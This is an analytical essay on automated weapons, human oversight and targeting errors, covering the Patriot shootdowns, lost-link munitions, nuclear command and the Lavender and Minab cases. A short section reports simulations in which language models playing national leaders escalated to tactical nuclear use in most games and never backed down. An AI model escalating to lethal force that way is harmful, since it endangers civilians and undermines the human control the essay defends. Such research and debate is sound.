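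His own case does not prove that claim, because the judgement that failed was human. A machine that does not tire and has no life to protect might have waited, but it might also have fired, because everything Ramos was told indicated an enemy position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was an even chance of an enemy position at that spot and that each of three sources was right four times in five. If the sources were independent, their agreement would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. That is a confidence of over 98 per cent, enough to pass the minimum in the worked example. But if the snipers and gunners had seen what the intercepts led them to expect, three reports would be little stronger evidence than one, and the proper figure could be close to 80 per cent. Devitt notes that, in general, combining evidence in this way helps only if the sources are independent. Software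 could allow for a link between sources only if someone entered that information or the software detected it.

A narrower rule, against firing toward friendly troops, might have helped Ramos more than a better estimate of where the enemy was. If every Ranger had carried a working tracker, software could have compared their positions with the line of fire and warned him or blocked the shot. Machines check distances well, and the planning assistant in *Policy Cards* has a similar rule to protect friendly forces. But if a faulty tracker showed a Ranger at an enemy position, the software would block the platoon's fire during an attack, so a platoon leader would need the power to override it.

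## Self-defence, lost communications and the risk of starting a war

People can override a machine only if they have time to act and can communicate with it. A crew under missile attack may not have time, and jamming can cut an operator off from a weapon already in flight. If whoever authorised the weapon beforehand misjudged what would happen, it may kill a pilot, break a ceasefire or, in peacetime, start a war.

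### Automatic air defence

A sea-skimming missile that comes over a ship's horizon 24 km away at 300 metres a second will arrive in 80 seconds. One that flies three times as fast will arrive in less than half a minute. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, identify it and fire, and the interceptor has to reach it.

Automatic defences save some of those seconds. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at whatever has got through a ship's other defences. Aegis links a warship's radar to its missiles. The crew can set conditions in advance, such as a target's speed, height and bearing, under which Aegis will engage without a further order.

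Patriot does a similar job on land. An old U.S. Army manual describes two settings, one for identifying aircraft (automatic or manual) and one for engaging them (automatic or semi-automatic). In semi-automatic engagement, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic engagement, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks near-complete automation made sense for Safeguard because almost any risk of error was acceptable in a nuclear war. Patriot operates in lower and busier airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first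 told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using Patriot against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991.

Weapons control status, a one-word setting that ranges from "free" to "hold", limits an automatic system much as it limits a crew. But even "weapons hold", the strictest setting, allows self-defence, so the crew may fire if the software labels a track as a missile heading for the battery.

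### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired.

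The software had matched the Tornado's descent to a very broad description of an anti-radiation missile, based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that did not show in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted IFF signal but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

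American investigators found no negligence. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they decided the crew had followed the existing rules of engagement. The RAF inquiry agreed but blamed the rules, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

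The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no air defence role in the invasion, only the job of stopping ballistic missiles and the right to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The crew could therefore have fired at the Tornado only in self-defence, and they had that justification because the software labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile. Whoever chose the software's broad description of such missiles had in effect written a rule of engagement, probably without thinking of it as one.

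### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. A Patriot missile nevertheless killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, on 2 April as he flew his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how the error spread. One battery reported an Iraqi missile, and a command centre accepted the report. A second battery then detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others seem more credible, but, as with the three sources that misled Ray Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan, their agreement was weak evidence if they had a common cause. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Theodore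 Postol, a physicist quoted by MIT Technology Review, suggested that batteries placed close together may have picked up one another's radar signals.

Accounts differ on whether anyone gave an order to fire. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft instead. If Hawley is right, the standby rule gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

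NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found breaches of standard launch procedure, but the published summary did not explain them. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement, but Central Command announced that it would discipline no one.

### What the military changed

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, responded by barring them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile may arrive before approval is given. No more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

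The Army increased oversight of firing decisions and trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and on how to question the system's classifications, but it did not make the training much longer. A general had described the problem of supervising the system to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that any amount of training would make people reliable supervisors of a system that hardly ever needs them.

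The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. It pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the invasion, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18 per cent of its eleven engagements. That share was high because friendly aircraft far outnumbered real targets, as with the lorries in the battery's search box.

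Leaving the decision to people does not solve the problem either. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was diving towards them. CNAS argues that better automation might have prevented the disaster by relieving overloaded officers.

In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had just taken over and did not know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty, so the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts. Investigators quoted by Task & Purpose called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy's statement, reported by Janes, also blamed a lack of joint training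 and a crew that did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough.

ARI argues that designers largely fix the conditions for oversight before a system reaches its operators. That argument fits the Patriot case better than the *Gettysburg* one. The Patriot crew could have waited, but the designers had given them a broad threat description and an automatic mode with few chances to intervene. On *Gettysburg*, people failed to use available information that the jets were friendly.

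### Whose self-defence?

People were near the Patriot radar that the Tornado seemed to threaten. If the site had been unmanned, it is much less clear that anyone could have claimed self-defence.

A machine has no life to protect, so it has no right of self-defence in the sense that a soldier does. But the American Standing Rules count attacks on designated property as hostile acts, so the military may sometimes use force to protect equipment. In that case the interest being protected is the state's, and someone with the authority has to decide that the equipment is worth killing for.

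President Trump faced a related choice in June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. He said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due because a general expected it to kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Retaliation is not self-defence, but it raises the same question of how many deaths the loss of a machine can justify. If a program had fired back automatically, the president would not have been able to make that decision.

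The political theorist Heather Roff took this further, arguing that if a country puts autonomous weapons in its front line, an invader at first destroys only property, which does not justify a lethal response. Phillips (2021), who discusses her argument in *The Automation of Authority*, replies that the country is defending its territory, not the machines. That is a good answer for an invasion, but it is a poor one when a drone is attacked over international waters, where the country may have nothing to defend except the drone.

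Under the invented rules card, self-defence is "always allowed". The battery's soldiers would understand that as permission to protect themselves and one another. A programmer who applied it to the munition could let it dive on any anti-aircraft gun in the box that fired at it, or on a farmer who shot at it over his house, although the card allows attacks only on missile launchers. The self-defence rule should cover only people, and a separate rule should state whether the force may kill to save a machine.

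This also helps to explain the Air Force's decision in 2003 to ban firing Patriot in self-defence. Under the Standing Rules a unit commander always keeps the right to defend the unit. The ban is easier to reconcile with that rule if the right belongs to the soldiers and does not guarantee them the use of every weapon they have. Patriot crews could still take cover or switch off the radar, which would have made it harder for a real anti-radiation missile to find them.

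### A munition that nobody can reach

Suppose the loitering munition leaves at six in the morning with permission to attack launchers until noon. Jamming cuts its link at seven. At nine the government suspends all attacks so that peace talks can begin. The battery commander gets the order at once but cannot pass it to the munition, so whether it still attacks depends on an instruction written before launch.

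| Instruction if the link fails | What the munition does | Effect on the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home, or comes down in a safe place | Respects it without having received it |
| Hold fire | Circles, and attacks only if the link comes back | Respects it, and can resume if told to |
| Continue on the last authority | Attacks launchers until noon | May break it at any time for three hours |
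| Defend itself only | Attacks whatever attacks it | May break it if a gun crew has not heard the news |

If a weapon returns or holds fire when it loses communications, the government stays in control, but an enemy can stop the attack with a jammer, which may be much cheaper than the munitions. Letting the weapon continue on the last authority it received removes the reward for jamming, but the government can no longer withdraw its permission.

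Human soldiers who were out of contact have also kept fighting after a war ended. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant sent to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders never to surrender, fought on until 1974. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as enemy tricks, and he and his companions killed a number of islanders. He gave up only when his former commanding officer flew out and read him an order to stop. Onoda could have believed the leaflets, but a munition without a communications link has no way to receive word that peace talks have begun.

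A time limit on the permission greatly reduces the danger. If a force's rules of engagement change at random about once every ten days, the chance of a change during a six-hour patrol is 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5 per cent. Over thirty days without contact, it is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. In practice, governments change the rules during crises and negotiations, when an unwanted attack would do most harm, so a planner should shorten the permission when talks seem likely.

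How far the attack has gone when the link fails also matters. CNAS describes a bomb that releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Requiring a person to approve every warhead would take 40 operators and achieve little, because a government is unlikely to change its mind in those few seconds. Similar reasoning applies to a drone that loses its link just before reaching a target its operator has chosen. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 reflected this distinction. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact, it was not allowed to start selecting targets that no operator had chosen.

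A better link is an obvious remedy for the longer search. CNAS says a data link could have dealt with the Pentagon's worries about the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, but would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack.

*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) proposes, as a compromise, that a weapon which completely loses communications should generally not engage. Bell, a US Army colonel, wrote the paper as an Army War College fellow at Duke University. He would allow exceptions for specific contingencies that commanders have examined before the mission and programmed into the weapon. Even then, the weapon would have to stay within strict limits of time and area and be able to return to base or deactivate itself. The commander would carry more responsibility than usual for making sure that its targeting instructions were lawful.

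The default protects political control, and the limits on time and area contain the damage when an exception goes wrong. But a commander reviews the contingencies before launch, so his approval can be as out of date as any other instruction. Under Bell's proposal, the munition would stop at seven o'clock unless "launcher found while jammed" was on the approved list. If it was, the munition could attack at half past nine and violate the suspension. A commander could approve that exception in good faith, and many would want to, because they most need the weapon when communications are jammed.

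Bell responds to the objection that such limits help less scrupulous enemies by arguing that unrestrained weapons are brittle and easy to deceive. That may be true, but it does not help a commander whose weapons return to base whenever the enemy jams them. It would be safer to limit the exceptions to tasks that a change of policy would rarely affect, such as shooting down a missile aimed at a ship, and to accept that jamming can sometimes stop the rest.

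### A war that no government chose

In the jamming case, a government has already chosen to fight. Phillips, a philosopher, is concerned with weapons that are active in peacetime and decide for themselves when to start fighting. He thinks most of the debate has focused on how autonomous weapons behave during a war and neglected the principles that govern going to war. These require, among other things, a just cause, a last resort and a *proper authority*, which usually means a state that represents its citizens.

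Phillips imagines the best possible case, in which a country deploys a system that watches armed groups around the world and can act against them. The system pieces together evidence of a real, imminent attack that diplomacy cannot prevent. It sends machines that capture or kill only people liable to attack and keep civilian harm to a minimum. The government may receive a notice, but too late to change anything. Phillips argues that the war is unjust even though everything else went well, because the government neither knew about the conflict nor chose it, and so no proper authority went to war. It is also unclear whether the law of armed conflict applies, and so whether it protects the people attacked.

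One objection is that the government did choose, when it switched the system on. Phillips notes that international law already attributes some conduct to states that did not foresee it, citing the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. He replies that the system's advocates want it to enforce the law impartially, as the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has proposed, and not to express a nation's political will.

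This answers MacIntosh, but not a government that wants its own policy carried out faster. A more direct objection to the legal precedent is that, under the same articles, a state is responsible even when its officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Attribution therefore determines who must make amends, but it does not show that the government made the decision. The limits of the delegation thesis also apply to prior authorisation. A government that switches on a system that may attack any group, anywhere, at any time has decided very little about the war that follows.

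Others would drop the requirement of proper authority. The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that a war which meets the other conditions for a just war does not become unjust because the wrong party wages it. Phillips adds that proper authorities start many unjust wars, and that a competent machine would probably not have invaded Iraq in 2003. He also gives Yitzhak Benbaji's opposing argument that authority matters because it gives people a veto. Citizens can object to a war fought in their name, and so can the people it is meant to help, as Kuwaitis could have done in 1991. Their objection is good evidence that something is wrong with the cause, but they cannot object in time if the war is over before they hear of it.

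Phillips concludes that such weapons conflict with the present principles, but leaves open whether states should ban the weapons or revise the principles. The veto argument is the best reason for keeping the principle, and it holds even if the machines are competent. It is weaker when the threat would arrive before anyone could be consulted, which is why automatic defence against incoming missiles is easier to accept than automatic attacks on the people who might launch them.

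No government is known to have built the system Phillips describes. A standing permission to fire on intruders is more likely to start an unplanned conflict. In November 2015 Turkish fighters shot down a Russian bomber that, by Turkey's account, had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. Turkey had tightened its rules of engagement in 2012, after Syria shot down one of its jets. Russia imposed sanctions but did not attack, because its leaders had time to decide how to respond. If both countries had let machines respond, they might have exchanged fire several more times before either government knew about the first exchange.

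### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne tested how language models behave when they make such decisions. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

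At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated much more when there was a deadline, which is worrying if machines are used because time is short.

The design of Payne's games may have encouraged escalation. They began in a serious crisis, and in 86 per cent of them a simulated accident made at least one action more severe than the model had chosen. The models also had no real country at risk. Payne did not run the same games with human leaders, so we cannot tell from the 95 per cent figure whether models are more aggressive than people would be. Drinkall's simulations had the same weakness.

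In an earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 200 national security experts and to language models that simulated them. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. A single action can start a war in a crisis, so broad agreement is not very reassuring. These studies show that a government could not assume its model would share its reluctance to use nuclear weapons, though none of them shows that a model would start a war if someone let it.

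### Nuclear weapons

Governments with nuclear weapons have had to decide what happens if there is no time to ask political leaders for permission, or no leader left to ask. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised several senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the White House. The following year Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops could not use them without a code from higher authority.

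The Soviet submarine B-59 had no such lock on its nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The crew had been out of touch with Moscow when American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine to the surface. According to some crew members, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted the torpedo made ready, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

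Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the Trident submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. The reported choices include retaliating, not retaliating, and leaving the decision to the commander. The letters are instructions for when communications are lost, but a person must still read them and carry them out. In the 1980s the Soviet Union automated more of this process with Perimeter, which could send launch orders to its missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. Its designers considered making it fully automatic, but the version that entered service required a few officers in a bunker to authorise the launch.

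The United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, though in different words. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join these statements.

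These are political commitments that cannot be verified. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have publicly withdrawn the Lima statement, but a later president can replace a posture review without asking Congress. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress set out a related policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

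The American review's wording covers more than the Lima statement, which applies only to "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, saw a satellite system report five American missiles on their way. He judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so the Lima commitment would not have required a human in his job. A government could replace an officer like him with software, still keep that commitment, and leave its leader a few minutes to decide how to respond to a false alarm.

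## When people approve targets that a machine has proposed

If software did Stanislav Petrov's job, it would only advise the officers above it. Military headquarters already use decision-support systems in much the same way to choose targets, and each strike still counts as a human decision. How much the person approving a strike really decides depends on how much she can find out about the target before she has to answer.

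### From the database to the strike

Armed forces call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the *kill chain*. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, says the steps in this sequence have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, among others. The main American software for this work is now Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and is used between the first intelligence gathering and the later reviews.

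Suppose that years ago an analyst recorded a building as a workshop for missile launchers. The table follows the building along the chain.

| Step | What happens | Rules of engagement (ROE) that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A database holds the building's position, its function and the date of the last check | None directly |
| Nomination | Software finds the record and adds the building to a list of possible targets | Which forces are hostile and which kinds of target are open to attack |
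| Ranking | Software puts the building 14th out of 200 | None, though commander's intent should guide the order |
| Legal and collateral checks | Staff confirm its military use and estimate civilian harm | Positive identification, protected sites, collateral damage threshold |
| Approval | An officer approves the attack | Engagement authority |
| Strike | A crew launches a missile at the coordinates | Limits on area and time |

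ROE cover the later steps in detail but hardly cover the data and the ranking, which software mostly handles. They seldom limit how old a record may be, although the rule on identification depends on it. If the workshop closed and a clinic moved in, the old record will mislead the lawyer, much as an outdated list of clinics would mislead the ethical governor. It will also mislead the staff who estimate civilian harm, because they will assume that the building holds only the few people expected in a workshop. Their estimate may then fall below the collateral damage threshold, in which case the strike will not go to the senior officer who would have examined it more closely.

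The ranking of targets matters because people run out of time to review them. If an officer can review only the first 50 buildings on a list of 200, the software and whoever set its priorities have determined which 150 nobody considers. She can still refuse any of the 50, but she cannot compare them with the rest.

In a coalition, a commander may not even know whose rules the recommendation reflects. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a target from a partner country's model. The partner's intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours building the case, but the commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike and his legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. He asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. He should apply his own, since Australian law and ROE still bind him, but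 he has little time to check whether the target meets them.

### The same rules at 200 targets a day

Suppose a headquarters has four reviewers who each work a ten-hour shift, giving them 2,400 minutes a day between them. Their ROE let them approve any strike expected to kill no more than five civilians. At first, analysts send them 10 targets a day. Then the headquarters installs software that proposes 200 a day.

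| | 10 targets a day | 200 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time per target | 240 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Most expected civilian deaths the rules permit | 50 a day | 1,000 a day |
| Reviewers needed for 240 minutes per target | 4 | 80 |

The permitted harm is twenty times as high, although no rule has changed. The 1,000 is a maximum, and most strikes would probably kill far fewer civilians than the rules allow, but the expected total rises twentyfold whatever the average per strike. If one civilian were expected to die for every two strikes, the daily total would rise from 5 to 100.

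Mistakes can increase faster than the number of targets when reviewers have less time for each one. Suppose that 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong, and that a reviewer catches nine in ten of these in four hours but only three in ten in 12 minutes. At 10 targets a day, with four hours for each, reviewers approve a wrong target about once in 50 days. At 200 a day, with 12 minutes for each, they approve nearly three wrong targets every day, 140 times as many.

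A limit on each strike does not limit the total across all strikes. The law does not limit the total either, because lawyers usually judge proportionality one attack at a time, and 200 attacks can each be proportionate. Governments had little need for a rule on the total when a shortage of analysts meant commanders could find only a few targets a day, but software removes that shortage.

The software could also reduce harm. If the headquarters still struck only 10 targets a day but chose them from 200 proposals, it could pick the ones with the fewest civilians nearby. That benefit depends on limiting the number of strikes, and a government that wants a limit has to order it. The government could cap the civilian deaths expected in a day and require a more senior officer to approve every strike beyond the cap. How much harm a campaign may do to civilians is a political question, so it makes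 sense for the decision to move up the chain of command as the number of expected deaths rises.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* a system much like the one in the 200-a-day case. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. A related system called Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings as targets.

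According to these accounts, Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong about roughly 10 per cent of them. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. Abraham's sources also alleged that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander.

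The Israeli military rejected this. The Cove reports that the military acknowledged Lavender but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, built to help human analysts rather than replace them. The military also described the published figures as "baseless in fact".

The article on The Cove rightly argues that an army using such software on a large scale needs a written procedure for human approval, whether officers take 20 seconds or 200. It concludes that the dispute over numbers does not affect its main point, but the numbers determine whether any procedure could work. At 20 seconds per name, the four reviewers in the invented headquarters would get through 37,000 names in about five days. At 200 seconds they would need seven weeks, and at four hours more than ten years. If the 10 per cent figure is right, 3,700 of the names would be mistakes, and checking that the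 target is male would catch very few of them.

Later reporting has supported the claims about thresholds better than the claims about review times. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order at the start of the war had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but that its forces had followed the law. The claim that reviews took 20 seconds still rests on Abraham's sources, and no outside body seems to have examined Lavender's records.

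The New York Times also found that Israel had briefly limited the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. An order of 8 October set the limit at 500, and commanders dropped it two days later. Michael Schmitt, the legal scholar who has defended the lawfulness of autonomous weapons, told the newspaper that officers might have read the limit as a quota to fill. That is a real danger with any published limit, but it is smaller if officers who reach the limit must refer the decision to a superior who has to justify going further.

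### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American attack on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times calls it the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

Counts of the dead differ. The newspaper gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency puts the total above 170 in *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*.

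The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the best account of the cause comes from unnamed officials who took part in it and spoke to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 picture shows painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database.

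In February 2026 the site was entered into Maven under its old label, along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise the list. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists, including matching targets to the operation's objectives, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

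Nobody from the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm looked at the site. The officials blamed this partly on Hegseth's staff cuts and partly on a decision not to involve the programme in the planning. Its reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had attacked the school recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that it was a civilian building. The mission also said the Americans had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without verifying it well enough.

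Bloomberg's sources do not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true if planners believed the commander was in a building they already thought was military. But the remedies differ, because a recent photograph could have corrected the old label, whereas a report about one man's whereabouts requires checking whoever supplied it.

The Pentagon's report could settle this. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon says the investigation continues. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not come out before the elections, and it does not seem to have appeared since. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay that for as long as it called the investigation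 unfinished.

### How much of the error was due to AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has confirmed that American forces used AI to help choose targets in Iran, but insisted that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven was generating and ranking targets. The Pentagon also used tools from the AI company Anthropic in the operation, although the two had fallen out over limits on how the tools could be used. Congress evidently knew little about the use of AI. Mehr News Agency quotes an American senator who said she had "no reason to believe" that AI had played any part in targeting there, but wanted to know for certain.

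The link to the school is less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that the site passed through Maven and that some staff relied on the software too much, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

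Palantir may well be right that the software did what it was built to do. The error was in the record before Maven processed it. People had made the same kind of mistake without AI when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The New Indian Express points out that no published evidence shows an AI system chose a school by itself.

The officials describe a less direct contribution. They say the software left less time for anyone to question the record, and its presence led some people to assume that someone already had. This is plausible and comes from people involved in the inquiry, but it remains an allegation until the report is public. Even if true, it would not be enough to show that a slower process would have spared the school, since the old label had survived years of slower work.

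Hitting 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours also does not prove that each review was hasty, because reviews could have begun before the strikes. Twenty reviewers working ten-hour days could spend four hours on each of 1,000 targets in twenty days. The Pentagon has not said how many reviewers it had or when they started.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that can hold hearings but cannot pass bills, took up these questions on 16 September at a hearing announced in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses included Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and the ethicist Joe Chapa. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human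 approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The hearing is better evidence of critics' fears than of what happened at Minab, because the list of witnesses included nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir and the hearing took place before Bloomberg published its account of the investigation.

### Why people agree with the machine

Psychologists call the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight *automation bias*. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the officials are right, the Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence made an error of omission.

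Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found two kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid and some with only the ordinary instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed the event more often than students without one. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted them.

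*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, is closer to military work. They asked members of the public in several countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make reviewers more likely to trust AI too much, at least for a while.

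Neither experiment tested serving officers choosing real targets. Professional training might make officers more careful than students, though the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to trust its system. Time pressure probably makes the problem worse, because checking the advice is the slow part of the job. Peter Layton, in an analysis for the British think tank RUSI that The Cove summarises, adds that AI gives more weight to what it can count than to what it cannot, and encourages people to act. Someone who reviews 200 proposals in a shift may come to treat approval as normal and feel that only refusals need justifying.

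The article on The Cove suggests procedures for approving a target. An operator would read out the recommendation, the model's confidence, the model's name and a warning about the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each in turn. A legal officer would then ask whether the evidence, independently of the AI, showed that the target was lawful. This last step is the most useful, because it makes people check a source other than the software. At Minab, though, a reviewer who checked only the main database would have found the same outdated label.

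Another suggestion is to require a second authority to approve riskier strikes. If all 200 daily targets in the hypothetical headquarters needed two reviewers, each reviewer would have six minutes per target instead of 12. The rule would help only if there were more staff or fewer targets, and only if the second reviewer did not simply trust the first.

A headquarters can test whether its reviewers are exercising judgment by adding invented targets with planted faults to the queue, such as a "barracks" with a playground in the latest photograph, and blocking them from ever reaching a launch crew. If reviewers approved most of these, their approval of real targets would mean little. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of imaginary weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and counting how many the screeners find. The number of refusals is a poor guide,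 because reviewers who approve everything may have excellent software or may not be looking.

### Software that looks for mistakes

Some targeting experts suggest using more AI to catch bad data, NDTV reports. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. Such a check might well have caught the error at Minab, where the school operated openly and the changes to the site were visible in satellite images. The software should not remove targets by itself, because an enemy could register a headquarters as a nursery on a public map.

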